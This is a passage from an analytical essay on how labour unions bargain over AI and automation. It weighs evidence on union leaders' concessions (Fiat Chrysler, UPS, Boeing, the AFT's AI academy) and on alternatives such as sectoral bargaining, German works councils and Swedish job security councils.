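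Unions have also set up ways to share knowledge about AI. The AFL-CIO created its Technology Institute in 2021 so that affiliates would not each have to hire researchers, and the institute now publishes policy proposals and supports bargaining. In Britain, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation, planned a full-day forum on bargaining over AI for March 2026, and its Welsh branch launched an introductory course for workplace representatives, according to the TUC's *Workers and Machines*. The public service union Unison has an online AI hub. In the United States, AI companies pay for some union training, which raises a question about the training's independence.

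German representatives have found more improvised methods. At a workshop with 26 of them, described in Koehne (2023), participants reported forming networks with other works councils, using checklists in negotiations, and agreeing to pilot projects before a full rollout. A pilot helps a union that lacks expertise because the union can see a system's effects instead of having to predict them.

There is little evidence yet on whether any of this improves contracts. In Germany, training and AI agreements increased in the same year, but AI use also increased, which would have given councils a reason to seek both. Writing a model clause is also far easier for an institute than helping hundreds of local negotiators win it.

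### Whether a union has to predict the technology

Defenders of bargaining can reply that a union doesn't need to forecast anything. A notice-and-bargain clause requires the employer to tell the union about each new tool and bargain over it. Amos Laor, the lawyer for the journalists' local, made roughly this point about Politico when he said that the tools might be new but the principles in the contract were not. The journalists had to know their stylebook and notice that nobody was editing the summaries, but they didn't have to know how a language model works.

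This is a good answer to the charge of technical ignorance, and the Commonwealth Bank case supports it too, since the union there relied on what staff knew about call volumes and overtime. But it has two weak points. First, somebody has to notice the tool, which was easy when Politico put AI summaries at the top of its homepage but would be much harder with software that ranks applicants or allocates work in the background. Even Kaiser's managers doubted they could list their own AI tools. Second, once the employer has given notice, the union has to make a counter-proposal, and to do that it needs to know the software's price and how well it performs.

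Employers do not know how AI will change work either. In the German survey, 71% of companies using AI said in 2025 that they wanted to experiment and test its potential. Forty companies had dropped AI applications in IT after a pilot, 21 in human resources and 15 in procurement, in some cases because they had expected too much. Politico's leaders told staff that in four months change had accelerated faster than any of them could have imagined. Böckler Impuls (2026), a magazine of the German unions' research foundation, reports that researchers on the union side think it is too early to predict AI's effects on jobs reliably.

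Both sides face this uncertainty, but it favours whichever can act later without the other's consent, and in most American contracts that is the employer. An employer with a broad management-rights clause can wait, buy the software if it turns out to work, and drop it if it does not. The union has to decide now what protection to ask for and what to give up for it.

A union that bargains early can benefit from the employer's doubts about AI. Suppose the call centre is at the start of its four-year contract, and software that could replace 240 people might arrive after two years. If it did, the firm would save $19.2m over the remaining two years by dismissing them. The dismissed workers would lose $7.2m between them if they could earn $35,000 a year elsewhere instead of $50,000. A firm that puts the chance of the software arriving at one in twenty should expect a ban on AI layoffs to cost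 it $960,000. A union that puts the chance at one in four should value the ban at $1.8m. Both would expect to gain if the workers gave up about $1.3m in pay for the ban, or roughly $1,100 a year each.

If the union also thought the chance was one in twenty, the ban would be worth only $360,000 to its members, and there would be no deal. So a union gains most from its knowledge when it takes the software seriously before the employer does, and it loses this advantage once a successful pilot has convinced both sides. These sums ignore severance. They also ignore that a worker may fear losing a job more than the average loss implies, which would make the ban worth more.

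Employers who say they doubt the technology do not always grant protections for little in return. The college in British Columbia and Hollywood's studios both said they were uncertain, yet refused the terms their unions had proposed. They may have feared a small chance of a very large cost, or thought the chance was higher than they admitted in bargaining.

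## Testing the claim that leaders are captured

Union negotiators may ask for too little because they don't know enough. The more serious charge is that they know they should ask for more but would rather not fight. Unions without power also sign weak contracts, so the most informative evidence is of concessions that leaders made when their leverage was high. Leverage is high when the employer is making money and can't run for long without the members, and the union is free to strike.

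Even then, capture is not the only explanation. John L. Lewis had a lot of leverage in 1950 and used it to trade miners' jobs for higher pay, which the miners who kept their jobs may well have wanted. So testing for capture also means checking what members chose when they had a say, and whether it turned out that the employer could have given more.

### Bribes at Fiat Chrysler

In the clearest American case of employers buying union leaders, Fiat Chrysler executives made more than $3.5m in illegal payments to officers of the United Auto Workers (UAW) between 2009 and 2016, according to the Justice Department's *FCA US LLC Charged for Making Illegal Payments to UAW Officials*. The money went through a joint training centre that was supposed to serve the company's workers. Executives paid off the $262,000 mortgage of a union vice-president, General Holiefield, and other officials used the centre's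 credit cards for golf, designer shoes and an Italian-made shotgun. The company agreed to plead guilty and pay a $30m fine. By January 2021 prosecutors had convicted fifteen people, including two former UAW presidents whose crime was stealing from the union rather than selling out to the employer.

Alphons Iacobelli, the company's head of labour relations, admitted that he made the payments to win "benefits, concessions, and advantages" in bargaining, according to the Justice Department. The union insisted that the scheme had not affected its contracts, Bloomberg Law reported.

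The small size of these bribes is no reason to think they bought nothing. If the company employed 40,000 union members for 2,000 hours a year each, a contract that cost it ten cents less per hour of work would save it $8m a year, enough to recover seven years of bribes in just over five months.

It is harder to show what concessions the payments bought. World Socialist Web Site (2017) connects them with lower wages for new hires and the end of the companies' duty to pay for retirees' health care. But those terms date from the 2007 contracts, two years before the payments covered by the criminal charges, and Ford and General Motors got them too. By 2015, Fiat Chrysler's labour costs were roughly $8 to $10 an hour lower than its rivals', mostly because nearly half its workers were on the lower pay scale. General Motors sued, claiming that the bribes had bought this advantage. The courts dismissed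 the case without deciding whether they had, and the trial judge pointed out that the direct victims of any such scheme would be Fiat Chrysler's own workers. Another explanation for the gap is that the company did much of its hiring after its 2009 bankruptcy, when every new worker started on the lower scale.

The best evidence that members lost something is the 2015 contract. Norwood Jewell, who later went to prison for taking the company's money, was the top UAW official responsible for bargaining with Fiat Chrysler that year. Members voted about two to one against the deal he brought them. They then accepted an offer that let workers on the lower pay scale rise to about $29 an hour over eight years. The first deal had stopped at about $25. The company could evidently offer more, and the union's negotiators had recommended accepting less.

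The contracts improved after the corrupt officials had gone, as we would expect if bribery had made them weak. In 2023 members elected Shawn Fain, a critic of the old leadership, under the direct elections that the union adopted after the scandal. That autumn's strike won raises of 25% and ended most of the lower pay scale. But Ford and General Motors workers won similar gains, and prosecutors never charged either company with bribing the union. Bribery could therefore explain the improvement at only one of the three companies, whereas more militant leaders and a shortage of workers explain it at all three.

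### Dues that depend on cargo

A union can also have a lawful financial interest in automation. The East Coast dockworkers' union takes 10% of members' container royalties in dues but 0.9% of their ordinary pay, according to Labor Notes. At those rates, a member pays $1,350 in dues on wages of $150,000 and $2,000 on a royalty cheque of $20,000.

Suppose a port has 1,000 union members who each earn $100,000 a year, and it shares out $20m a year in royalties. The union collects $900,000 on wages and $2m on royalties, so its income depends much more on tonnage than on jobs. If new cranes remove half the jobs while cargo stays the same, the union loses only about 16% of its income. If the cranes also increase cargo by 25%, the union's income rises slightly, from $2.9m to $2.95m.

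This incentive is weak evidence that the union's leaders sold out their members. The 2025 contract is roughly what a union with this incentive would sign, since it restored full royalties and allowed more of the cranes that let a port handle more cargo. But members keep nine-tenths of the royalties, so a leader who cared only about current members' income would have signed it too. The union also won a ban on driverless terminals, even though such terminals would have moved a great deal of cargo with very few members. The incentive does give members a good reason to ask for the same dues rate on both kinds of income.

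### The teachers' academy

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has about 1.8 million members, openly takes money from AI companies. In July 2025 it announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, meant to train 400,000 teachers over five years on a budget of $23m. Microsoft is giving $12.5m, OpenAI $10m and Anthropic $500,000. OpenAI describes $2m of its contribution as help in kind, such as engineering support and computing access. The AFT says the idea came from Roy Bahat, a member who runs Bloomberg's venture capital arm and joined the academy's board.

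These companies do not employ the teachers, most of whom work for school districts. The worry is that the union will go easy on firms whose products the districts could use to replace staff. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a critical compilation of public sources, gives an example. Sal Khan, whose Khan Academy offers a chatbot for teachers, has compared such software to having several graduate students in every classroom, and the AFT represents thousands of graduate teaching assistants.

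The terms give the union some protection. *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025) reports that teachers design and lead the training, that it covers tools from several companies, and that the union owns the materials. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, said "we went to them" because nobody else was offering help. But the contracts with the companies are not public, so members cannot check what else they contain.

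The money is also small for a union of this size, at $4.6m a year, or about $2.56 a member. Locals pay the national union $20.43 a month for each full member, according to the AFT's (2026) convention papers. The union could have paid for the academy itself, and avoided the conflict of interest, by raising those dues by about 21 cents a month. It could also afford to lose the money, so the funding gives the companies little leverage.

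Members' main objection is that union leaders did not consult them. AFT's executive council endorsed the academy on 22 July 2025, two weeks after its launch, in *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*. Lois Weiner, a writer and teacher-union activist, told Truthout (2026) that the leaders had acted without "informed debate with union members". Trevor Griffey, an officer of an AFT local in California, thinks the national union spends too much effort helping teachers adapt to AI and too little organising them in their districts.

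The Washington Teachers' Union took the complaint to the AFT's convention in July 2026. It argued in its resolution that the union's closeness to AI companies was "corrupting the image and credibility of our union" and made it harder to demand strict rules. Delegates did not vote on the resolution separately. According to AFT's *2026 Committee Reports Volume One* (2026), the committee treated it as precluded by a longer resolution from the executive council, which promised to promote the academy. *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026) reports that delegates adopted the leadership's plan and gave Weingarten a tenth two-year term.

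This looks like Michels's account of how leaders manage dissent, but the plan does not seem like the work of a captured union. It calls for a tax on technology companies, enforceable bargaining rights over AI, and a ban on AI tools for elementary pupils. Sparks (2026) reports in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* that Weingarten criticised the industry's "overwhelming influence" over legislatures. She also said that the companies had kept their promise to stay out of the curriculum but had been slow to accept the union's safety standards, which would force them to change their products.

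In September 2026 Microsoft signed an agreement on safety and privacy in schools, which the AFT (2026) called "legally enforceable". World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that the agreement expires in two years, applies to a district only if the district asks, and leaves out general products such as Copilot and Teams, which schools use every day. If this description is right, the agreement is much narrower than the union suggests. But the site goes too far in saying that the union has agreed to police its members for Microsoft. Its evidence is that the rules against using AI to grade or discipline pupils bind teachers, though many teachers want those rules.

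An earlier episode suggests that members can stop such funding. The AFT took more than $7.3m from the Gates Foundation between 2009 and 2014, and Weingarten ended the arrangement after members objected, according to the same compilation of sources. The academy seems to have given the companies goodwill and an introduction to teachers, but there is no sign yet that it has weakened the union's bargaining position.

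### Data centres and the building trades

Some unions gain from AI because their members build the data centres it runs on. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed pausing data centre construction until federal safeguards are in place. Nurses', professors' and flight attendants' unions backed the bill, while many construction unions opposed it, according to Truthout. The electricians' union gave members a ready-made social media post against any ban. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that building workers are already benefiting from the boom.

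An electricians' leader who opposes the pause is serving the union's members. Any harm falls on workers in other unions or in no union. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir makes this argument when he warns against a short burst of construction jobs "at the cost of the decimation of many, many long-term jobs". A pause might not save those jobs, because an employer can run AI software in a data centre abroad.

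The problem is more serious for the AFL-CIO, the federation that both kinds of union belong to. Its president, Liz Shuler, wants rules on AI but opposes the pause. The federation also has a partnership with Microsoft, which promised in 2023 to stay neutral when the federation's unions try to organise its workers. Neutrality helps unions, and most of the benefit goes to workers who do not have a union yet. But a federation that depends on a company's goodwill to recruit members has some reason to avoid a public fight with it.

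### UPS before and after a change of leaders

A leader's outlook is harder to document than a mortgage payment, but one way to look for its effects is to compare contracts at the same employer before and after the leadership changes. The parcel company UPS is a good example.

In 2018 the Teamsters, then led by James P. Hoffa, agreed to a contract that created a new class of lower-paid drivers. Members voted against it by 54% to 46%. The leaders put it into force anyway, under a rule that required a two-thirds vote to reject a contract if fewer than half the members voted. The union abolished the rule in 2021, and later that year its members elected Sean O'Brien, who had the support of the reform group Teamsters for a Democratic Union.

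O'Brien spent a year preparing about 340,000 members for a strike, and UPS signed the 2023 contract without one. The contract abolished the lower tier of drivers and raised pay by at least $7.50 an hour over five years. It also included promises by UPS to create 7,500 full-time jobs and fill 22,500 vacancies. Members approved it with 86% of the vote.

So leaders with a different outlook won very different terms, although UPS could also afford more. Its profit was about $11.5bn in 2022, up from $4.8bn in 2018.

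The contract did not stop UPS from shrinking. The company cut about 48,000 jobs in 2025, including about 34,000 in operations, and closed 93 buildings. It also offered drivers $1,800 per year of service to leave. A driver with 25 years would get $45,000, less than half a year's pay at the top rate. In the spring of 2026, UPS announced 27 more closures, according to WSWS. UPS attributes the cuts mainly to its decision to cut the parcels it carries for Amazon by more than half. It is also automating many of the buildings it keeps.

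The union says UPS is breaking the contract. O'Brien said the company owes the Teamsters 30,000 jobs, and the union told drivers to refuse the buyouts. Dissenters think the trouble began with the contract. Teamsters Mobilize had urged members to vote no in 2023, mainly because part-time workers would start at $21 an hour instead of the $25 it wanted. The World Socialist Web Site's *US East coast dock union’s “solution” to automation in new contract* claims that union leaders won the votes at UPS and the carmakers "under false pretenses" and then met the layoffs with "guilty silence".

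The charge of silence is not true of the Teamsters, who attacked the buyouts in public. The complaint about the contract is stronger. In 2023 the union had more leverage over UPS than it had had in a generation, and it used that leverage to win better pay and new full-time jobs, but not a limit on closing buildings. O'Brien's reputation as a fighter made a large difference to wages but much less to who decides how many parcel centres there are. This could mean that even militant leaders accept that decision as management's. But UPS did not announce that it would cut its Amazon deliveries until January 2025, and members who had been angry for years about the lower-paid class of drivers would probably not have given up its abolition for a clause on closures.

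### Whether democratic or radical unions concede less

If the demands of office make leaders cautious, unions that hold their officers closely to account should fight harder. The classic study of such a union is *Union Democracy* (1956) by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, which examines why the International Typographical Union, the printers' union, had escaped Michels's law. The union had two organised parties that regularly replaced each other in office. The book credits this partly to the printers' busy social life, which let members hear about union politics through channels the officers did not control. Printers were also well paid, so an officer who lost an election could return to the trade without a great fall in income, which made defeat easier to accept.

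The researchers did much of their work in the New York local that Bertram Powers later led. The local's veto delayed new machines for years, which is some evidence that democracy helps. But in 1974 its members, who had real control over their union, chose almost unanimously to let their jobs disappear as they retired.

In work that led to their book *Left Out* (2003), Judith Stepan-Norris and Maurice Zeitlin compared local contracts that industrial unions with different political leanings signed in California between 1937 and 1955. Unions with Communist leaders or allies were less likely to sign away management rights and more likely to keep some right to strike during the contract. This is the best statistical evidence that leaders' beliefs affect contract terms. It is also consistent with the record of one such union, the United Electrical Workers, which long kept a right to strike at its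 Erie plant. But the left-wing unions may have organised workers who were already more militant, and the contracts predate most of the automation in question.

The West Coast dockworkers also had left-wing leaders, and they sold their work rules in 1960. Harry Bridges led the 1934 strike and was still president 26 years later. His career fits Hyman's view that long service makes officials cautious, as does Powers's between the 1962 strike and the 1974 settlement. But containers and computers kept improving, so a newly elected militant might have signed the same agreements.

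*In the Interest of Others* (Ahlquist and Levi, 2013) compares the West Coast dockworkers' union with the East Coast one and the Teamsters, as well as an Australian dockworkers' union. West Coast members could remove officers fairly easily, and officers earned about as much as a well-paid longshoreman. East Coast leaders earned far more and faced less challenge from members. The book mainly tries to explain why some unions take up political causes that bring their members no direct benefit. It finds that leaders could ask members to support such causes if they also delivered good contracts and were open about what they stood for.

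Their comparison is also useful for automation, because the two American dock unions do the same work and have similar power over trade. The East Coast union has kept out the robotic terminals that the West Coast union accepted in 2008 in return for maintenance work. If unaccountable leaders give way to employers, the East Coast union should have conceded more, since Labor Notes reported that Harold Daggett and his son several times went ahead without the rest of the negotiating team. This is fairly strong evidence that a democratic structure does not by itself produce a tougher contract on automation.

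The East Coast contract also contains an example of what Mills feared. In the video presenting the deal to members, Harold Daggett said the union had pledged to the employers to deal with absenteeism, and he promised to see to it personally. The World Socialist Web Site calls this acting as a "labor police force". Daggett argued that dockworkers who don't turn up help the employers' case for machines. He may be right, but the union has still taken on one of management's jobs.

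### When members vote no

Members sometimes overrule their leaders and get a better offer. The votes below all concern contracts that the leaders had recommended.

| Employer | Vote against | Terms members turned down | Terms members later accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler, 2015 | about 65% | Lower pay scale stops at about $25 an hour | About $29 after eight years |
| John Deere, 2021 | 90% | Raise of 5% or 6% at once, no pension for new hires | Raise of 10% at once, pension kept |
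| Boeing, 2024 | about 95% | Raises totalling 25% over four years | Raises totalling 38% over four years |

The most notable case is Boeing, where members won more by rejecting an offer their leader had recommended. The Machinists' union represented about 33,000 workers there, and Boeing badly needed to build planes to recover from a safety crisis. The local's president, Jon Holden, recommended the first offer, saying he could not guarantee that a strike would win more. Members struck for 53 days and rejected a second offer with a 35% raise before 59% voted to accept the third. A worker on the average wage of about $75,600 lost roughly $11,000 in pay during the strike, but the final deal included a $12,000 bonus, up from $3,000 in the first offer. By the contract's last year, its raises would be worth around $10,000 a year more than those in the first offer.

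The union's leverage was high, and its leaders had settled for much less than Boeing could pay. Capture would produce that pattern, but there is no evidence that anyone at the local was working for Boeing, and Holden went on to lead the strike. A leader can honestly underestimate what a company will pay, and the reason Holden gave was the caution that Hyman describes. The leaders had also put job security near the centre of the deal, winning a promise that Boeing would build its next airliner in the Seattle area, but members voted the deal down over pay and pensions.

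Rejecting a contract does not always help members. Members of four railway unions turned down a national contract in 2022, and Congress imposed it on them. At Boeing, members rejected a contract that ended their traditional pension in November 2013, while the company was threatening to build a new plane elsewhere. The Machinists' national leaders ordered another vote in January 2014 over the objections of the local's officers, and a slightly improved version passed with 51%. The national officers were more willing to settle than the local ones, as the critics would expect. But Boeing's threat was credible, because it had already opened an assembly line in South Carolina.

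These cases suggest that leaders often settle too early, which supports the claim that holding union office makes them cautious. But the cases are a selected group and provide little evidence about technology. Members rejected these offers mainly over pay, pensions and bonuses, and none of the later offers gave them control over new machines.

### Large majorities and small turnouts

Most contracts pass easily, and leaders cite the majority as proof of support. Critics reply that few people voted. In an extreme case, fewer than one in five eligible members voted for the actors' 2026 contract. At UPS in 2023, turnout was 58%, and almost exactly half of all eligible members voted yes.

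Low turnout alone does not show whether the actors who did not vote were content with the contract, resigned to it, or had not worked in years. The contract would have had majority support if about 40% of them had favoured it, which seems likely, since opponents had a stronger reason to vote. But people also do not vote when they see no good alternative, and the actors' alternative was another strike during a slump. At UPS in 2018, union leaders counted non-votes as consent under the union's own rules, and three years later the same members elected new leaders.

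## Proposed alternatives to bargaining one employer at a time

Members of the Teamsters and the United Auto Workers (UAW) replaced their leaders and then won much better pay, but new leaders still have to bargain under the same law. Many people who think American bargaining fails workers would rather change that law, or copy the rights that workers have in Germany and Sweden. Others want workers to organise without union officials. Most of these ideas have been tried somewhere, but few have been in use long enough to have a track record with AI.

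### Making it easier to get a first contract

The Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act is American unions' main legislative demand. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*, it would ban employers from making staff attend meetings to hear the employer's views on unions, fine companies and their officers for breaking labour law, and change the rules that classify many workers as independent contractors. Gruenberg (2026), in *AFL-CIO’s Calemine defends PRO Act vs GOP union-bashing*, adds that it would repeal state right-to-work laws, send stalled first contracts to arbitration and stop employers from permanently replacing strikers.

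The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on it. At a House hearing on 3 December 2026, several Democrats, whose party takes control of the chamber in January, promised to bring it back quickly. It would still need to pass the Senate, and President Trump would probably veto it.

Virginia Foxx, a Republican, told the hearing that under the bill "unions would win every strike". That is an exaggeration, and it will become a bigger one as AI improves. The bill would stop a firm from hiring people to permanently replace strikers, but not from using software to do their work. In 1974 the New York *Daily News* beat its printers by using machines rather than replacement printers.

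These provisions also do not settle whether an employer must bargain over a decision to automate. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* recommends clarifying the right to bargain about AI as a further step. In the call centre, that would end the argument over *Fibreboard* and let the union strike for limits on the software once its contract expired. The firm could still go ahead with the software if bargaining reached an impasse.

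The Faster Labor Contracts Act copies just one part of the PRO Act. The House passed it 230 to 193 in June 2026, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *House approves bill to speed up union contract negotiations* (2026). An employer would have to start talks within 10 days. After 90 days either side could call in federal mediators, and 30 days later a panel of three arbitrators would settle the contract. It would bind both sides for two years unless they agreed otherwise.

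The bill would help a new union get a contract before the employer has finished automating. But the arbitration panel would consider factors such as the employer's finances, the cost of living, and pay and benefits at similar companies, which are more useful for setting wages than for deciding on an AI clause. Arbitrators who look for AI clauses at comparable firms will usually find none, so they may well leave them out of the contract.

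Employers' groups object that an outsider cannot know a workplace well enough to write its first contract. They also doubt that the federal mediation service, now down to about 90 employees, could handle the cases. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, opposes the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *20 Republicans buck leadership to pass labor regulations bill*. If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January, the House will have to start again.

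### One agreement for a whole industry

The PRO Act would keep most bargaining between a union and one employer. Under sectoral bargaining, one or more unions negotiate with a group of employers, and the terms apply to every workplace in the industry, including those without a union.

The case for sectoral bargaining on AI is mainly about competition. Suppose the call centre promises to keep its 300 people while a rival dismisses 240 and installs the software. On the figures used earlier, the rival's costs are $9.6m a year lower, so it can charge less and take the first firm's customers. If one agreement binds both firms, neither can undercut the other this way. Equitable Growth also thinks unions could use sectoral talks to secure continued pay and retraining for people whose jobs disappear.

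Some American unions already bargain with many employers at once. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* gives several examples from 2026, including a New York hotel agreement that covers nearly 30,000 workers at 250 hotels. In Chicago, car dealers outside the employers' association can accept the association's terms by signing a "me too" agreement. But a union can only propose that employers bargain together, and the resulting contract does not bind firms that stay out.

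*New Modeling Shows Sectoral Bargaining Could Dramatically Expand Union Coverage*, from the Center for American Progress, which supports the policy, projects that a law making sectoral bargaining widespread would raise the share of American workers with a union contract from about 11% to 29%, or from 16.5 million people to 42.4 million. Seven in ten workers would still have no union contract.

The share of workers covered by union agreements in Europe depends on how far the law extends each agreement. Equitable Growth puts coverage at a little under half of workers in Germany and nearly all in Belgium. Belgium's government routinely makes sectoral agreements binding on every employer in the industry, whereas German employers can leave their association, or join it on terms that exempt them from its pay deals.

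Wider coverage wouldn't necessarily save jobs. The coal agreement of 1950 was about as close to sectoral bargaining as the United States has come, and it did not stop customers from switching to oil. A sectoral ban on AI layoffs would face a similar problem if companies could send their calls to a contractor abroad. A union would also have to be willing to ask for the ban.

Sectoral bargaining may also make unions less accountable. The Economic Policy Institute, which favours it, warns that most covered workers would pay no dues and have no part in the union's decisions. If Michels was right to worry that members cannot control union officials, sectoral bargaining would probably make that problem worse.

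### What states can do without Congress

Federal law also restricts states that want to try alternatives themselves. Under a doctrine called preemption, a state cannot regulate private-sector bargaining that the National Labor Relations Act already governs. *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, a November 2026 brief from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, proposes that Congress lift preemption for bargaining with several employers over AI and related technologies. That is a much smaller change than rewriting the Act, and it would let some states go ahead while others did nothing.

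The Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026) at Harvard Law School has drafted a model state law on sectoral bargaining. Its findings describe automation and AI as industry-wide problems that employer-level bargaining handles badly. States could use the law now for workers whom the National Labor Relations Act leaves out. According to the Center's *Model Sectoral Law User Guide FAQ* (2026), they could also adopt it quickly for everyone else if the Supreme Court struck down the Act.

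The draft declares that the state has an interest in "displacing labor market competition by authorizing and supervising" the setting of standards. This wording seems intended to address antitrust law. Under *Pennington*, the coal case, a union can lose its antitrust exemption by agreeing with some employers on terms for others, which is roughly what sectoral bargaining does. But courts generally let a state replace competition if it states that policy clearly and supervises the result.

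Massachusetts is the first state to put sectoral bargaining into practice, for its 70,000 rideshare drivers, whom companies like Uber treat as independent contractors. A union needed signed cards from only 25% of the drivers to represent them all, and it won that right in May 2026. If talks fail, either side can ask for mediation after 180 days and binding arbitration 30 days later. An approved agreement will apply to every rideshare company in the state.

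California has passed a similar law for 800,000 drivers, and its bargaining subjects include "deactivation", the removal of a driver from the app. The Economic Policy Institute's summary of these laws does not mention driverless taxis, the obvious threat to these jobs. Higher pay for drivers could bring driverless taxis sooner, for the reasons economists give.

### A standards board in practice

States have more freedom to create standards boards, on which representatives of workers, employers and the government recommend or set minimum terms for an industry. The government enforces these terms as law. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025) sees the boards as the route open to states while federal preemption lasts.

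Minnesota's Nursing Home Workforce Standards Board is among the more effective so far. Its nine members are the heads of three state departments, three worker representatives and three employer representatives. The governor appoints the six representatives. The board can write binding rules on pay and related matters and make recommendations on safety. Its first rules, in 2024, provided for time-and-a-half pay on certain holidays and a minimum wage of $19 an hour in 2026 and $20.50 in 2027. The minimum wage still needed federal approval in the summer of 2026. Workers also get an hour of training on their rights every two years from board-certified organisations.

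These gains went to people who mostly could not have won them alone, but none concerns technology. The Economic Policy Institute lists a dozen boards that states and cities have created since 2018, for industries such as home care, farm work and fast food, and mentions no AI rule from any of them. This is probably because the boards' purpose is to raise low wages. A board for insurance offices or call centres could in principle require notice and severance when software replaces people, but nobody has set one up.

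Wage boards also depend on politicians. California's Fast Food Council can raise wages for the whole industry, but its chair resigned in June 2025. A year later, the governor had not named a successor and the council had not met. The labour-law blog OnLabor calls wage boards "no substitute for unions".

Employers are not the only ones who object to these proposals on legal grounds. *Politics, Preemption, and Minimum Labor Standards* (2026), an article in the William & Mary Law Review, counts sectoral wages and industry councils among the measures through which unions themselves are eroding the federal Act. Unions could reply that the Act has done little for them lately, but they would lose a good deal if hostile state governments gained the same freedom to write their own rules.

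### A say before the software arrives

German law gives employees rights over new technology that don't depend on a union contract. Workers at any site with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, and the employer pays its costs. The council's powers under the Works Constitution Act vary a good deal by subject.

| What management wants to do | What the works council can do | If they cannot agree |
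|---|---|---|
| Use software that can monitor staff | Withhold consent | A conciliation board with a neutral chair decides |
| Introduce new work processes, including AI | Demand information and consultation early on | Management decides |
| Adopt guidelines for hiring, transfers or dismissals, even if AI writes them | Withhold consent | The conciliation board decides |
| Make mass layoffs | Negotiate over the plan and over compensation | Management decides on the layoffs, but the board can usually impose compensation |
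| Dismiss one person | Demand a hearing first | Management can go ahead, but a dismissal without the hearing is void |

The right over monitoring is the most powerful of these in practice. The Act refers to devices "designed" to monitor behaviour or performance, but the Federal Labour Court has long read this to include any device capable of it, whatever the employer intends. Most office software records who did what and when, so it needs the council's agreement. But in January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT, because they used their own accounts and the employer could not see the data.

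The council's right to an outside expert on AI is useful because the council often has to judge a system before anyone at the company has used it. The council still has to agree with the employer on who the expert is and what the work will cost.

In a German version of the call centre, the council could hold up the software until the two sides agreed on what it would record about the 60 people who stayed. That could take months, and management might offer concessions on jobs to save time. But a conciliation board could rule only on the monitoring. The firm could still dismiss the other 240, though it would owe them compensation. A common German rule of thumb is half a month's pay for each year of service, or about $20,800 for someone earning $50,000 after ten years at the firm. An American employer that skips effects bargaining usually owes each worker about two weeks' pay.

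Congress would have to change the law before American employers could copy this arrangement. The National Labor Relations Act bars employers from supporting a labour organisation, to stop them from setting up unions they control, and this generally rules out works councils.

### Whether codetermination turns representatives into managers of layoffs

German law provides some basis for the WSWS charge that union officials help enforce layoffs in the name of "social partnership". A works council may not call a strike and must cooperate with management for the good of both the staff and the business. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, but the chair, whom the shareholders can choose, breaks ties.

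Critics have more evidence from Volkswagen. In 2007 a court convicted its personnel chief, Peter Hartz, over illegal payments and favours to the head of the works council, Klaus Volkert, who was sentenced to prison in 2008. The bribery was similar to that at Fiat Chrysler, though workers' representatives at Volkswagen had unusual power. In December 2024 the company, the works council and the metalworkers' union agreed to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030.

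The agreement can be defended on the grounds that management wanted worse. Volkswagen had ended its long-standing job guarantee and threatened to close German factories. Around 100,000 workers joined short strikes, and the final agreement ruled out compulsory layoffs until the end of 2030, with the job cuts to come through retirement and voluntary exits. The works council could not strike, but the union could, and many of the same people belong to both. Workers' representatives still help to plan the job losses under this settlement, much as they do under an attrition-only clause.

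The broader evidence suggests that works councils do not act as agents of management. In the matched comparisons, workers in German plants with a council were more likely to keep their jobs when robots arrived. Worker seats on company boards seem to matter less. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies founded before and after a 1994 change in the law that removed these seats from some new firms. The seats had little effect on wages, and companies that had them invested more. There is therefore no sign that board representation hurt workers, and little sign that it helped them.

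### Sweden's job security councils

Sweden accepts most layoffs and spends money on helping the workers who lose their jobs. Much of this help comes from job security councils, which are funds that unions and employers' associations run together under collective agreements. The oldest large one, TRR, has served white-collar workers in private companies since 1974, and a similar fund for manual workers dates from 2004. Laid-off workers get a personal adviser, often before their notice period ends, as well as help with applications and sometimes training. Older white-collar workers may also get a supplement to unemployment benefit.

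In a 2015 review, the OECD found that more than 85% of Swedish workers who lost their jobs in layoffs were back in work within a year, one of the highest rates among the countries it had studied. The councils are not responsible for all of this, because many of these people would have found work anyway, particularly in good years. The figure also does not show whether the new jobs paid as well. White-collar workers have tended to get more help than manual workers.

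The funds work as insurance, so they rely on layoffs being rare. Employers have traditionally paid about 0.3% of their payroll. At that rate, the call centre, with a payroll of $15m, would pay $45,000 a year, or $180,000 over a four-year contract. That is $750 for each of the 240 people it dismisses, which wouldn't buy much advice or training, so most of the money has to come from firms that are not cutting jobs. If AI led many firms to dismiss people at once, contributions would have to rise sharply. Even then, advisers could help call-centre workers into other kinds of work only if employers were hiring.

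Since 2022 the Swedish state has extended the idea beyond union contracts by offering basic advice to people whose employers have no collective agreement. It also pays grants of up to 80% of earnings, below a cap, to experienced workers who study for up to a year. Support like this probably helps explain why Swedish unions have been fairly relaxed about new machinery. The support protects workers' income for a while but gives them no say over the technology.

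### Rank-and-file committees and opposition slates

None of these laws would satisfy critics who think union officials are the problem. WSWS promotes committees meant to replace officials' control, but they have little track record. It lists committees among autoworkers, teachers, postal workers, bus drivers, and Amazon and logistics workers but gives no membership figures.

The clearest measure of support for shop-floor committees is the UAW's first direct election for president, in 2022. Will Lehman, a worker at Mack Trucks in Pennsylvania, ran on a promise to abolish the union's bureaucracy and hand power to such committees. He won nearly 5,000 votes, about 5% of the total. Only around one in ten members voted. Lehman went to court to extend the deadline because many members had not heard about the election, but the judge ruled against him.

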